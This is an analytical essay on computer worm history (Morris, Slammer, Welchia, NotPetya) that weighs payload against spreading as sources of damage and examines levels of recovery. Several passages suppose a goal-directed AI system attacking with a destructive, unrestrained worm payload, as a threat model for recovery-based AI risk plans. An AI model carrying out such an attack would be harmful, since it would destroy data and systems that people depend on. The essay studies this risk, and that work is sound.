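# How much of a computer worm's damage depends on its payload, and whether past recoveries relied on attackers' restraint

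## Payload, damage and recovery: the terms and the argument

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without needing a person to run each copy. It gets in through flaws in widely used services, according to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). A virus hides inside another file and spreads when a user opens that file. The distinction is blurry, and people often call a program a worm even when it arrives by email and needs a click. The idea is older than the public internet. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* featured a "tapeworm" program running loose through a network, and within a few years researchers at Xerox had built working versions for peaceful purposes. The Morris worm brought the subject to wide notice in 1988.

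A worm's payload is whatever it does besides spreading. According to one argument, the payload decides how much damage an outbreak does, and victims of past outbreaks recovered because the attackers chose mild payloads. If so, past recoveries give little assurance that victims would recover from an attacker who chose a more harmful one. Such an attacker might be a goal-directed AI system, meaning one that selects and revises its actions to bring about an outcome, whether or not a person chose that outcome. Testing the argument requires separating the several things that "damage" and "recovery" can each mean.

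### Where the harm comes from

Some of the harm comes from the spreading itself. Every copy of a worm uses processor time and network capacity looking for new victims, and enough copies will overload both. This is side-effect damage, and it can reach well beyond the infected machines. Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, noted that Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in 2001, disrupted internet routing, and that Slammer, which had no payload, disrupted cash machines and airline schedules in 2003.

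The payload is the more obvious source of damage, but the victims' own response can also cause a lot, and people tend to overlook it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files on computers in at least 100 countries and demanded money for the key. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) counted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts as affected. Infections locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption but no infection (a few did turn out to have some infected devices). Trusts in this larger group had, for example, shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough that day, and staff went back to pen and paper. These counts don't show how severe the harm was, though, and the five hospital trusts that had to send emergency patients elsewhere were all infected.

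Cutting connections has costs too. During the 1988 outbreak the University of California, San Diego took its campus off the outside network for six hours while staff cleared the worm, which one of them, in the Los Angeles Times' *Containing Computer Virus*, described as inconvenient but not a major problem. It isn't always so cheap. NIST, the US standards institute, points out in its 2013 guide to handling malware that switching off one service may break others that depend on it. It also warns that some malware does extra damage when it loses its connection: a program that can no longer reach its controller might overwrite the whole disk. (The guide builds on a more general one about security incidents, which NIST (2025) has since replaced.)

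The three sources are hard to separate in a real outbreak. Victims may shut down their systems as a precaution before anybody knows what the payload does. The cost of the shutdown then depends on what they fear, and would be much the same if the worm turned out to be harmless.

### What payloads do

Weaver and colleagues sorted payloads into thirteen classes and reported that attackers had already used most of them. The table includes any worm or virus they named as an example.

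| Payload class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None or non-working | Nothing beyond the load from spreading, which also advertises vulnerable machines | Morris, Slammer |
| Internet remote control | Leaves a way in through which outsiders can run programs | Code Red II |
| Spam relay | Sends junk mail through the victim's machine | Sobig |
| Web proxy | Hides illegal websites behind the victim's machine | Sobig |
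| Internet denial of service | Floods a chosen site with traffic | Code Red, Yaha |
| Data collection | Finds and sends out sensitive files | SirCam, by accident |
| Access for sale | Lets paying customers into particular machines | |
| Data damage | Erases, alters or encrypts data | Chernobyl, Klez |
| Physical-world remote control | Takes over equipment that computers run, such as industrial plant | |
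| Physical-world denial of service | Ties up emergency telephone lines or fills mailboxes | |
| Physical-world reconnaissance | Surveys telephone lines for a later attack | |
| Physical-world damage | Makes the computer itself unusable | Chernobyl |
| Worm maintenance | Fetches new code for the worm | Sonic, Hybris |

Only payloads in the data damage and physical damage classes are designed to destroy what the victim owns. Most of the others use the victim's machine for someone else's benefit, and an attacker who wants to send spam through a computer needs it to keep running.

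The data damage class covers two kinds of payload that now need to be kept separate. Ransomware encrypts data and offers the key for money, so recovery is possible in principle. A wiper is meant to destroy data or make machines unusable, with no working way to undo it. Encryption can serve either purpose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that encrypted data becomes permanently inaccessible if nobody saves or transmits the key. Victims can't tell the two apart by a ransom note, because wipers can display one too. The American Hospital Association passed on a US government warning that WhisperGate, malware used against organisations in Ukraine, displays a fake ransom note although no payment will recover the data. NotPetya did much the same in 2017. Some wipers are part of worms. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Destruction* lists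 CanisterWorm, whose wiper components can delete entire clusters of machines.

Weaver and colleagues found that a missing or non-working payload was "by far the most common" kind. They gave no counts, so it is hard to judge how reliable the finding is, and it covers only worms up to 2003. They explained that a bug in a worm's spreading code usually stops it from spreading, whereas a bug in the payload does not, so worms with broken payloads are more likely to be noticed. Two years later, Paxson still called botched payloads "the norm". Code Red's author, for example, programmed it to flood the White House website at a fixed numerical address. The attack failed because the White House moved the site to another address, which does not suggest that the author was holding back.

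"Harmless worm" can mean at least three things. The worm may have no payload, though it can still do a lot of damage by spreading, as Slammer did. Its author may have meant no harm. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms written at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre to use idle computers overnight. Shoch and Hupp left a small one running one evening and came back to find 100 dead machines around the building. Or the worm may do no damage. Creeper, on the early Arpanet, is supposed to have only copied itself and displayed "I'm the creeper. Catch me if you can!", although the 1988 news article *The Computer Jam* treats the story as computer science folklore.

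### Levels of recovery

Recoverability is how fully, how fast and at what cost victims can return to their earlier state. It has several levels, each of which requires more from the victim than the one before.

The mildest form of recovery is a restart. The Xerox machines had crashed, but they were still available to anyone who walked up and restarted them. A restart works only if someone can get to the machine and the worm has stopped circulating. Shoch and Hupp found at first that a restarted computer would run briefly before the worm took it over again, and some of the machines were behind locked doors. They ended the outbreak with an emergency command, built in beforehand, that told every copy of the worm to stop.

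If the worm is still circulating, the victim has to clean and patch, which means removing the worm and closing the hole that let it in. That takes a tool that recognises the worm, a patch from the software's maker, and a way to reach every machine. NIST warns that reinfections can continue for days, weeks or months.

Reinstalling the operating system and programs is the next step up. NIST recommends it when an intruder had administrator-level access or could have had it through a backdoor, when the malware replaced system files, when the machine stays unstable after cleaning, or when it is unclear how far the infection went. The payload of Code Red II was only a backdoor, but it let in anyone with a web browser, so by NIST's rule every infected machine needed rebuilding, even if nobody had used the backdoor. Rebuilding requires clean copies of the software and many staff hours, and NIST advises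 organisations to estimate those hours in advance for an attack that hits a large share of their workstations.

If the data is also gone, the victim must restore it from a backup. The backup must predate the damage and have been stored where the worm could not reach it, and any work done since it was made is lost. A backup can also contain the malware, and restoring it would then bring back the infection.

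Some payloads could force the victim to replace hardware. Weaver and colleagues considered a worm that overwrites the built-in software a computer needs to start. That software often sits on a chip soldered to the main board, so a machine without a protected spare copy would need a new board. One office would only need the money for replacements, but recovery for a million victims in the same week would also depend on how many boards the suppliers had.

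Finally, some losses can't be reversed by any amount of work: data with no surviving copy, leaked secrets, and records altered without anyone noticing. A victim can change a stolen password but can't make a stolen archive private again. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that an attacker in control of a million machines could search them for passwords, card numbers and archived email, and could also corrupt the data on them or send out false information from users' own desktops. Paxson's example of slow damage is Witty, a 2004 worm that gradually corrupted random parts of the disk. Such damage can reach the backups before anyone notices it.

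How disruptive an outbreak looks is a poor guide to its level. A worm that jams a network for a day may require only restarts and patches. If a worm quietly copies files, the loss can be permanent even though every computer still works normally.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The payload largely determines how much damage a worm does.
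2. Most past worms carried payloads that spared their victims' data, or carried none.
3. They did so because the attackers held back.
4. A goal-directed AI system might not hold back.

The conclusion is that recovery from past worms is weak evidence that people could recover from an attack by such a system.

Premise 1 needs some arithmetic before it is worth disputing. Total damage is roughly a worm's reach (the number of machines it infects) multiplied by the damage per host (the average loss for each infected machine, including lost working time), plus any harm to people whose machines were not infected. The payload mostly affects the damage per host. Paxson gave two figures for the cost of wiping a disk, $550 and $2,550, and thought that a better-designed version of Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003, could have infected ten million machines. Multiplying these gives $5.5 billion or $25.5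 billion, and a tenfold change in reach would matter as much as a tenfold change in the cost per machine. He and Weaver put the damage from a hypothetical well-designed worm at $50 billion. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reported this as a crude figure for the worst plausible attack on the United States, but Paxson called it a lower bound in his slides the following year.

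The 2003 taxonomy supports premise 2 for its own period, with the reservation about missing counts, but gives much less support to premise 3. Restraint means choosing not to do harm that one has the ability and opportunity to do, so an attacker whose payload fails because of a bug has not shown restraint. Paxson guessed that the worm writers of his day were "in it for kicks", or perhaps testing, which is closer to a lack of interest in doing harm than to holding back. There are real cases of restraint. Shoch and Hupp left the software for writing to disks out of their worms because they thought that writing on a colleague's disk would be "a profoundly antisocial act". But they were researchers working among their own colleagues, and it would be rash to assume that whoever wrote Code Red had the same scruples.

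Premise 3 remains tenable because Weaver and colleagues' taxonomy treats a worm's payload as independent of how the worm travels and starts up. A worm that spread widely with an empty payload could therefore, in principle, have spread as widely with a destructive one. Whether the worms' writers had the skill and the wish to make them destructive is a historical question.

Premise 4 claims only a possibility, so the argument supports only a warning. It does point to an assumption in the older literature, that the attackers behind worms are human. Weaver and colleagues listed the motives for worms as curiosity, pride, commercial advantage, extortion, two kinds of protest, terrorism and war, and suggested that removing the motive is sometimes the easiest defence, since humans write the worms. An AI system pursuing its own goal would not obviously fit any of these motives.

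This matters for any plan to manage the risks of AI by recovering from harm instead of preventing it. Such a plan accepts that some attacks will succeed and assumes that enough will survive them to repair the damage at a bearable cost. Defenders lost control of a great many machines to past worms and later got them back, but how well this supports the plan depends on why they recovered. If they recovered because they had patches, backups and people who knew what to do, the case for resilience carries over at least partly to an AI attacker, and more of the same preparation should help. If they recovered because hardly anyone had tried to destroy the backups or tamper with the records, the plan is untested against the kind of attack it would most need to withstand, and faster repair would do nothing for losses that can't be repaired.

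## Worms without a destructive payload: Morris, Slammer and Welchia

Worms that were not designed to destroy anything show most clearly how much harm spreading alone can do. The Morris worm and Slammer carried no payload, while Welchia, released in 2003, carried one intended to repair the machines it reached. Nearly all the harm from these worms came from their spreading or from the response to it.

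Self-copying programs were causing damage as a side effect of spreading before any of these three worms appeared. *Worms*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes a Christmas card program that spread through IBM's internal network and two others in December 1987. When a user ran it, it drew a greeting on the screen and sent a copy of itself to everyone in the user's address file. Because somebody had to run each copy, it wasn't strictly a worm. It contained nothing malicious, but the copies multiplied until they clogged servers and communication lines.

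### The Morris worm, November 1988

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, and its main users were researchers. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the internet from a computer at MIT. On each machine it reached, the program collected the names of users and other computers. It then tried to break into those computers by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between certain machines without a password. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that some sites found it had quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Once inside a computer, the program only copied itself and repeated the process.

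According to the Second Circuit appeals court's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he designed it to use little processor time. He also made it check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another, since several copies would slow the machine down and expose the worm. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by programming a machine to always report that it had a copy, so Morris made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He expected routine shutdowns, typically every week or two, to clear out any surplus copies.

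Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would reach machines it had already infected. It was designed to install another copy on such a machine one time in seven, so a machine reached 70 times in an evening would pick up about ten extra copies, each of which searched for more machines to infect.

The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who analysed the program at MIT, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that when several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of one another, most of them could escape the check permanently. On a heavily loaded machine, the exchange between an old copy and a new one could time out, and the new copy then kept running. Even a copy that the check had marked to quit did a good deal of work first, including a round of password guessing. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made the check more likely to fail and let more copies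 keep running. Some computers became too busy to do anything else, and others failed completely when they ran out of memory or of space to track running programs.

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, the US General Accounting Office's 1989 report to Congress, concluded that the Morris worm had not destroyed or altered files, intercepted private mail, revealed data or passwords, or corrupted databases. Eichin and Rochlis added that it left no "time bombs" to go off later, and that it almost never gained the privileged access an intruder needs to control a whole machine.

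Nobody knew this on the first night. Spafford recalled that many people feared the program was quietly altering system files or destroying information while they looked for a cure. To find out, teams at MIT and Berkeley had to turn the program back into readable code, which they finished by the morning of 4 November. Both teams thought the code should stay private, because someone could easily modify it and release a damaging version before most sites had closed the holes.

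Stopping the worm took less time than understanding it. By 5 a.m. on Thursday 3 November, less than 12 hours after the first sightings, the Berkeley group had published interim measures, including a partial patch for the mail program. By about 9 p.m. it had published patches for all the flaws, and Purdue University had found another simple way to block the worm. Restarting a machine wasn't enough, because the worm soon came back, as the Xerox worm had. GAO reported that most sites were clear by Friday evening, mainly thanks to university experts.

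The response was improvised, and parts of it backfired. Many sites cut off their mail as soon as they learned that the worm was using it. Eichin and Rochlis called this a serious mistake because it delayed some critical messages by as much as 20 hours. The worm also had other ways in, so a machine without mail could stay infected and receive no news of the cure. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard anonymously sent out a warning with instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. GAO found that users who had spotted the worm didn't know whom to tell, and that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had no specialist on site, received conflicting advice about fixes. More than a month later, several software makers had reportedly still not supplied patches. Even so, most sites recovered in two days, because they only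 had to clean and patch their machines and had no data to restore.

The number of machines the Morris worm infected is uncertain. The usual figure is 6,000, which GAO traced to press accounts. The press reportedly took MIT's estimate that 10 per cent of its own machines were infected and applied that rate to the whole internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000.

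The same researcher put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end is probably too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone estimated their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, a total of $172,500, mostly in staff time. The appeals court put the cost per installation at $200 to more than $53,000. The Morris worm's damage per host can't be estimated reliably, because its reach is uncertain by a factor of six and its cost by a factor of 100.

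Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version of the worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it changed them. Nobody released such a version, but the judgement is credible. The worm already had the access to delete files belonging to the accounts it broke into, and the teams that had studied it most closely were worried enough to withhold its code.

### What the court decided about intent

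A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The relevant part punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and, by doing so, damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to both halves of the offence, so the government had to prove that he meant to keep people from using their computers as well as to get in.

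He had some evidence for this reading. The Senate's report on the bill referred to people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data, and the House committee described the offence as "malicious damage". The Second Circuit gave more weight to how the wording had changed. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 law, but when it rewrote the provision two years later, it stated the mental requirement only once, next to the access. The court concluded that the government had to prove only intent to gain access, and it upheld Morris's conviction. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

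In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), another appeals court likewise rejected the argument that the provision's later, 1994 version required intent to cause damage (cited in Kerr, 2003, *Cybercrime's Scope*).

Under the ruling, the jury could convict Morris whether or not he meant to crash the machines, so his conviction does not establish that he was malicious.

### SQL Slammer, January 2003

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, and in a smaller version bundled with other products. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, found that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 machines in total. Their monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treated this as a minimum because a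 programming mistake kept some copies of the worm from ever probing the monitored addresses.

Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as three or four sentences of English. It only sent copies of itself to random addresses, as fast as the infected machine and its connection allowed.

A worm of this kind grows exponentially at first. The number of infected machines is proportional to e^(kt), where t is time and k measures how quickly each copy finds new victims, and growth levels off as uninfected machines run out. Slammer initially doubled every 8 seconds. *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) takes this figure from an earlier report by Moore's group. At that rate, the worm would need about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes, to get from one machine to 75,000. Code Red eventually infected far more machines (over 359,000), but with a doubling time of 37 minutes it would have needed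 about ten hours to reach 75,000. Slammer fell behind this growth curve only because it filled the networks it was using. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, and the networks had little room for more.

This traffic caused most of the harm. The fastest probing that Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000 probes a second, or about 84 megabits a second at 404 bytes each. Most sites' internet connections could not carry as much as one infected machine could send. One or two such machines could therefore cut off every computer in the building, including those without the flaw. Routers and switches also crashed. Moore and colleagues thought the volume of traffic and the numbers of packets and new destinations had probably exhausted the equipment's processors or memory. The infected database servers had little capacity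 left for their own work.

Panko collected press reports of Slammer's effects. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working for a time, although Moore and colleagues mentioned only "portions" of the network. An emergency call centre near Seattle, which served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments, went back to paper. Most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections. Panko thought the damage would have been much worse on a working day in Europe or the United States.

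Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic. It was unusually easy to block because its packets were distinctive and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of service) that carried little essential traffic. Moore and colleagues noted that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. The filters cleared the networks but prevented hardly any infections, because the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine before the first filter was in place.

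Restarting a machine removed Slammer, because the worm ran in memory and left nothing on the disk. But the restart didn't fix the flaw, and thousands of other copies were still sending probes. If those probes had been spread evenly across the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, each address would have received one about every 80 seconds at the peak rate. This fits Panko's statement that most machines would catch the worm again within minutes. The owner had to install the patch before reconnecting.

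Microsoft had released that patch six months earlier. Many administrators had not installed it, partly because it required a lot of manual work and partly because many people didn't know they had the vulnerable software. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had patched all its servers in July 2002 but still suffered heavy congestion from infected desktop computers running the smaller version.

Recovery from Slammer was almost complete in the long run. In *Remembering SQL Slammer*, a retrospective from the network security company Netscout, Kristoff describes listening for the worm on about 300 systems twenty years after the outbreak. No copies arrived in several weeks. However, some of the emergency filters were still in place, and at one university they were blocking harmless traffic.

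Moore and colleagues judged that Slammer's effects "would likely have been far more severe" if it had carried a malicious payload, attacked a more widespread flaw or targeted a more popular service. Only the first of these concerns the payload, and the other two mostly concern reach, so their judgement supports the claim that payload matters but doesn't rank it above reach. Panko wrote that a malicious script would have badly damaged hundreds of thousands of database servers before anyone noticed. Panko's figure is several times the number Moore and colleagues counted, but the point about timing holds at either figure, because nobody could have stepped in to save the data during those ten minutes.

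The overload also helped defenders by making both worms easy to notice. Eichin and Rochlis considered the Morris worm's reinfection faults critical to its failure, because the load on the machines led people to notice the worm and fight back. Slammer was also very conspicuous. Moore and colleagues warned that a quieter worm might have sat unnoticed on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do harm later, and that defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. Side-effect damage therefore differs from payload damage in kind as well as amount. It is still harmful, but people notice it at once and it ends when the traffic stops.

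### Welchia, 2003

Unlike a worm with no payload, Welchia was designed to repair the machines it infected. According to *Worms*, it entered through a flaw in Windows, removed certain other worms, installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and was set to delete itself after 1 January 2004. The slides nevertheless reject it as a bad idea because it was unauthorised, had not been well tested, and generated more traffic than the worm it was meant to remove.

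The lack of testing was dangerous because even official patches sometimes broke things. Panko mentions a Windows NT patch, released in December 2002, that could crash users' computers and that Microsoft withdrew only the following February. An administrator who tries a patch on one machine first risks only that machine, but a worm that installs it wherever it spreads could crash a whole organisation's computers before anyone there had agreed to the repair.

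Welchia's author apparently meant it to help, but it caused the same traffic problem as Morris's worm. The load a worm puts on a network depends on how it searches for machines and how often it copies itself, so a helpful payload does not reduce that load.

Kristoff lists Nachi, another name for Welchia, with Slammer and several other fast worms, and reports that most criminal authors later learned to build in delays so that spreading alone would not jam the network. Spreading can still do damage, though. Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices to use them in flooding attacks. In one incident, its variants searched so aggressively for new devices that more than a million broadband customers lost service, even though the attackers had not launched a flood.

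A worm's spread alone can stop emergency dispatchers from using their computers and halt a research laboratory's work for a week. But the Morris worm and Slammer left their victims' files unchanged, and there is no sign that Welchia was designed to destroy any. The victims lost time and service, but could get back to work once they had removed the worm and closed the security hole.

### How much is known about the authors' intentions

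Whether these outcomes count as restraint depends on what the authors were trying to do, and the evidence for that is very uneven.

Morris's intentions are the best documented because he stood trial. The Second Circuit described his goal as demonstrating that security on computer networks was inadequate. His efforts to keep the worm's processor use low and his attempt to send out a cure fit that account. He also released the worm from MIT to disguise where it came from, and he made it hard to detect and hard to kill. The one-in-seven rule was another of these precautions. He accepted extra copies on other people's machines to stop their owners from keeping the worm out, which was reckless even if he never meant to crash anything.

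Morris came closer to restraint than most worm writers, because he had the skill and opportunity to erase files and didn't. It is harder to say how much credit he deserves, since erasing files would have added little to a demonstration of weak security. People disagreed even about whether his worm was destructive, and Spafford cautioned that intent and effect are sometimes difficult to judge.

Welchia's code suggests that its author meant well, because it is hard to see why someone bent on harm would patch the machines and set an expiry date. But the code doesn't show what else the author might have been willing to do.

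In a sidebar to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore and colleagues reported very few clues to the identity, location or motive of Slammer's author. Nobody had claimed responsibility for the worm, the code contained no signature or comments, and investigators had not found the first infected machine. The author was a competent but unremarkable programmer who had borrowed much of the code from a published example. Moore and colleagues called the worm's payload "benign", but that describes what the program did and isn't evidence of who wrote it or why.

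Panko offered an explanation that doesn't involve good will, arguing that Slammer was too small to hold a destructive payload. He allowed that it could have fetched one from another site, but thought this would have made it worse at spreading. If he was right, Slammer is a partial exception to Weaver and colleagues' view that a worm's payload is independent of how it travels, because a destructive payload would have slowed its spread.

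Kristoff goes further and calls the release "almost certainly accidental". In his account, the worm's author was a criminal who was still adjusting how it spread, probably meant to slow it down later, and let a copy escape by connecting a private test network to the internet. He bases this on the worm's disassembled code, but the code can't show how the copy escaped, and he presents that part as a theory. If he is right, Slammer had no payload because its author hadn't finished the worm, and the finished version might well have had one.

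## NotPetya: a wiper presented as ransomware

Unlike the Morris worm and Slammer, NotPetya destroyed its victims' files. It spread out of Ukraine on 27 June 2017, encrypted the computers it reached, and demanded $300 in bitcoin for a key that the attackers could not have supplied. Its name refers to Petya, a 2016 ransomware program that it closely resembled. Because NotPetya was both a worm and a wiper, it offers unusually direct evidence of how much a destructive payload adds to an outbreak's damage. But the evidence is hard to interpret because NotPetya differed from earlier worms in more than its payload.

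### The attack on 27 June 2017

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to send tax information to the government. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers describes the attack in detail, though its claims are allegations, not court findings. It alleges that the attackers gained access to M.E.Doc's code and tampered with its updates on three dates between April and June. The April update collected the registration numbers of the organisations that installed it. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, the attackers diverted traffic from the update server to a server they controlled in France. For a little over three hours, computers that tried to update M.E.Doc received NotPetya. The security company ESET (2017) noted that the update installed itself, so no user had to open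 anything.

Inside an organisation, NotPetya spread partly by exploiting a flaw in Windows with EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked that April. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. These passwords mattered a great deal because Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of the attack's economic effects, explained that NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer and use the passwords it found there to reach patched ones. An organisation that had updated nearly every machine could therefore still lose much of its network.

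After trying to spread, NotPetya encrypted dozens of types of files and restarted the computer. According to MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019), the restart came an hour after infection. The screen then showed what looked like a routine Windows disk check while the program encrypted the disk, and the ransom note followed.

NotPetya reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and 78 smaller sites, at 7:23 a.m. local time, about two hours after the attackers began distributing it in Ukraine. It arrived through a network connection to another infected organisation. Staff lost access to patients' histories and earlier test results and had to repeat laboratory work before operations. Systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology were unavailable for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

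### Why paying could not help

Ransomware such as the original Petya is designed so that the attacker can make the disk readable again. It encrypts the disk with a key, encrypts that key so that only the attacker can read it, and shows the victim the result as an "installation ID". The victim sends the ID with the payment, and the attacker recovers the disk key from it. According to *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*, an analysis by the antivirus company Kaspersky, the ID that NotPetya displayed was random data that did not contain the key, so the attacker could not have recovered the key from it.

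One of the readers who doubted Kaspersky's analysis suggested in a comment that the attacker might keep a table matching each random ID to its key. This is possible in principle, but the malware would have had to send the attackers every key along with its ID. Crosignani and colleagues wrote that the attack was not designed to keep track of the decryption codes, and US prosecutors likewise alleged that the attackers could not have restored the files of anyone who paid.

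ESET also found that the disk key contained characters the ransom screen would not accept, so even a victim who obtained the right key could not have typed it in. The email address for arranging payment stopped working soon after the outbreak. This made paying pointless in practice, but it is weak evidence of what the attackers had planned.

These findings concern the encryption of the disk. NotPetya had already encrypted individual files separately, and it is less clear whether those could be recovered. Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, compared the code on the ransom screen with the one in the text file that NotPetya left behind. He concluded that the screen's code was fake but the text file held a real key generated by the program. Any later decryption tool would have to start from the text file. The file encryption may therefore have been reversible in principle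 by whoever held the matching private key, although a victim whose disk was also encrypted would first have needed to get past the disk encryption.

### Whether the destruction was deliberate

Suiche, a security researcher, argued the day after the attack that real ransomware must be able to undo its changes, and that NotPetya could not. His main evidence came from the start of the disk, which holds the code a computer needs to start up. The 2016 Petya saved a recoverable copy of each block of data there before replacing it. The 2017 version saved only the first block and overwrote the next 18, which Suiche described as permanent and irreversible damage.

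Suiche later qualified this after others noted that on most machines those 18 blocks are mainly unused space, so overwriting them usually destroys nothing of value. He replied that the blocks do matter in some cases, and settled on calling the overwrite "sloppy". He kept his conclusion but added two pieces of evidence, Kaspersky's finding about the random ID and a function he had found that erased the first ten blocks outright. That function ran only if Kaspersky's antivirus program was active or if NotPetya failed to replace the startup code. The overwriting he first relied on is therefore weak evidence of a plan to destroy data, and the random ID is much stronger evidence.

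Poor programming could explain part of the damage. ESET believed that the attackers had deliberately made the disk unrecoverable, but thought they had made mistakes in the file encryption. NotPetya encrypted only the first megabyte of each file and neither renamed nor marked the files it changed, so it was hard to tell which ones were encrypted. For larger files, there was no way to check whether a key was correct. Suiche also reported a bug in the encryption process and signs that somebody had altered part of the old Petya program directly instead of rebuilding it from its source code. A criminal who reused someone else's ransomware without fully understanding it or having its author's private key might have caused damage that was equally hard to undo.

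That explanation fits the code better than it fits the record of the group that seems to have written it. ESET linked NotPetya to a group it called TeleBots, which had attacked Ukrainian targets with a wiper named KillDisk in December 2016. The first wave of those attacks overwrote files without giving any way to contact the attackers. In the second wave, the group added contact details and demanded 222 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000, which ESET took as a sign that the group didn't expect anyone to pay. NotPetya's list of file types to encrypt was very similar to KillDisk's. A group that had disguised a wiper as ransomware six months earlier is unlikely to have broken NotPetya's recovery system by accident. People able to take over a software company's updates could probably also have set up a working way to collect a ransom.

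The UK and US governments came to the same view in February 2018. DW quoted a British minister, Tariq Ahmad, as saying the UK government judged the Russian military responsible. The US government agreed hours later, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House called NotPetya part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, but its statement was a few sentences long and gave no evidence. Russia denied responsibility.

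The 2020 indictment charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and alleged that four of them had written parts of NotPetya. Prosecutors said the unit was the group that researchers called TeleBots, and described the ransom demand as "a ruse". They also alleged that some of the officers celebrated after releasing the malware. If the charges are true, the officers were trying to disable Ukrainian banks and electricity companies and had no use for the $300 payments that NotPetya demanded.

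Suiche thought the ransom note was meant to mislead the press. WannaCry had made headlines the month before, and a second apparent ransomware outbreak would draw attention toward criminals and away from a state. A fake note also delays recovery, because some victims will try to pay before they start rebuilding.

The evidence that the destruction was deliberate is strong, even though some of the file damage probably came from bugs. Both can be true, because a programmer who intends to destroy data has little reason to check that decryption works.

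### Whether the attackers meant it to spread worldwide

An attacker can intend to destroy data in one country but not everywhere. Crosignani and colleagues wrote that NotPetya "inadvertently spread beyond its original target", and ESET concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread.

The design gives some support to this. WannaCry used EternalBlue against computers across the internet, but NotPetya used it only against addresses on the local network. ESET traced the infections in other countries to companies with private network connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. The worm treated offices on the same private network as local, even when they were in another country. The choice of M.E.Doc as the entry point also suggests a Ukrainian target, because hardly anyone outside the country had a reason to run it.

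Prosecutors, by contrast, alleged that NotPetya was built to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims, and that the officers acted regardless of the consequences for innocent parties. The attackers had spent weeks collecting the registration numbers of M.E.Doc's users. Every organisation doing business in Ukraine, including multinationals, has such a number, so the attackers could have learned that foreign firms were on the list. They may not have checked, or may not have cared. The officers allegedly celebrated the attack, but that doesn't show whether they wanted the worm to spread abroad, because they could have been pleased with the damage in Ukraine alone.

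Recklessness explains this evidence better than an accident or a plan to hit the whole world. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Morris had also misjudged how fast his worm would multiply, but most sites lost only a couple of days' work, whereas the NotPetya attackers' mistake destroyed data at companies they may never have thought about.

### What NotPetya cost

The White House's published statement put NotPetya's damage only at "billions of dollars", although the widely repeated figure of $10 billion is often credited to the White House. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* mentions estimates of as much as $10 billion. That figure is safer to treat as a rough upper estimate than as an official count.

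Individual companies' losses are better documented because listed companies had to report them to investors. The first figures came out within months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* collected several, and CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reported Merck's first figures, $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in other costs. Crosignani and colleagues later compiled fuller figures from company filings and press reports.

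| Company | First figure | Later figure | What the later figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $310 million | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing and repair costs |
| FedEx (through TNT Express) | $300 million | $400 million | TNT's lost revenue and the cost of restoring systems |
| Maersk (shipping) | $200–300 million | $300 million | Lost revenue, restoring systems and exceptional costs |
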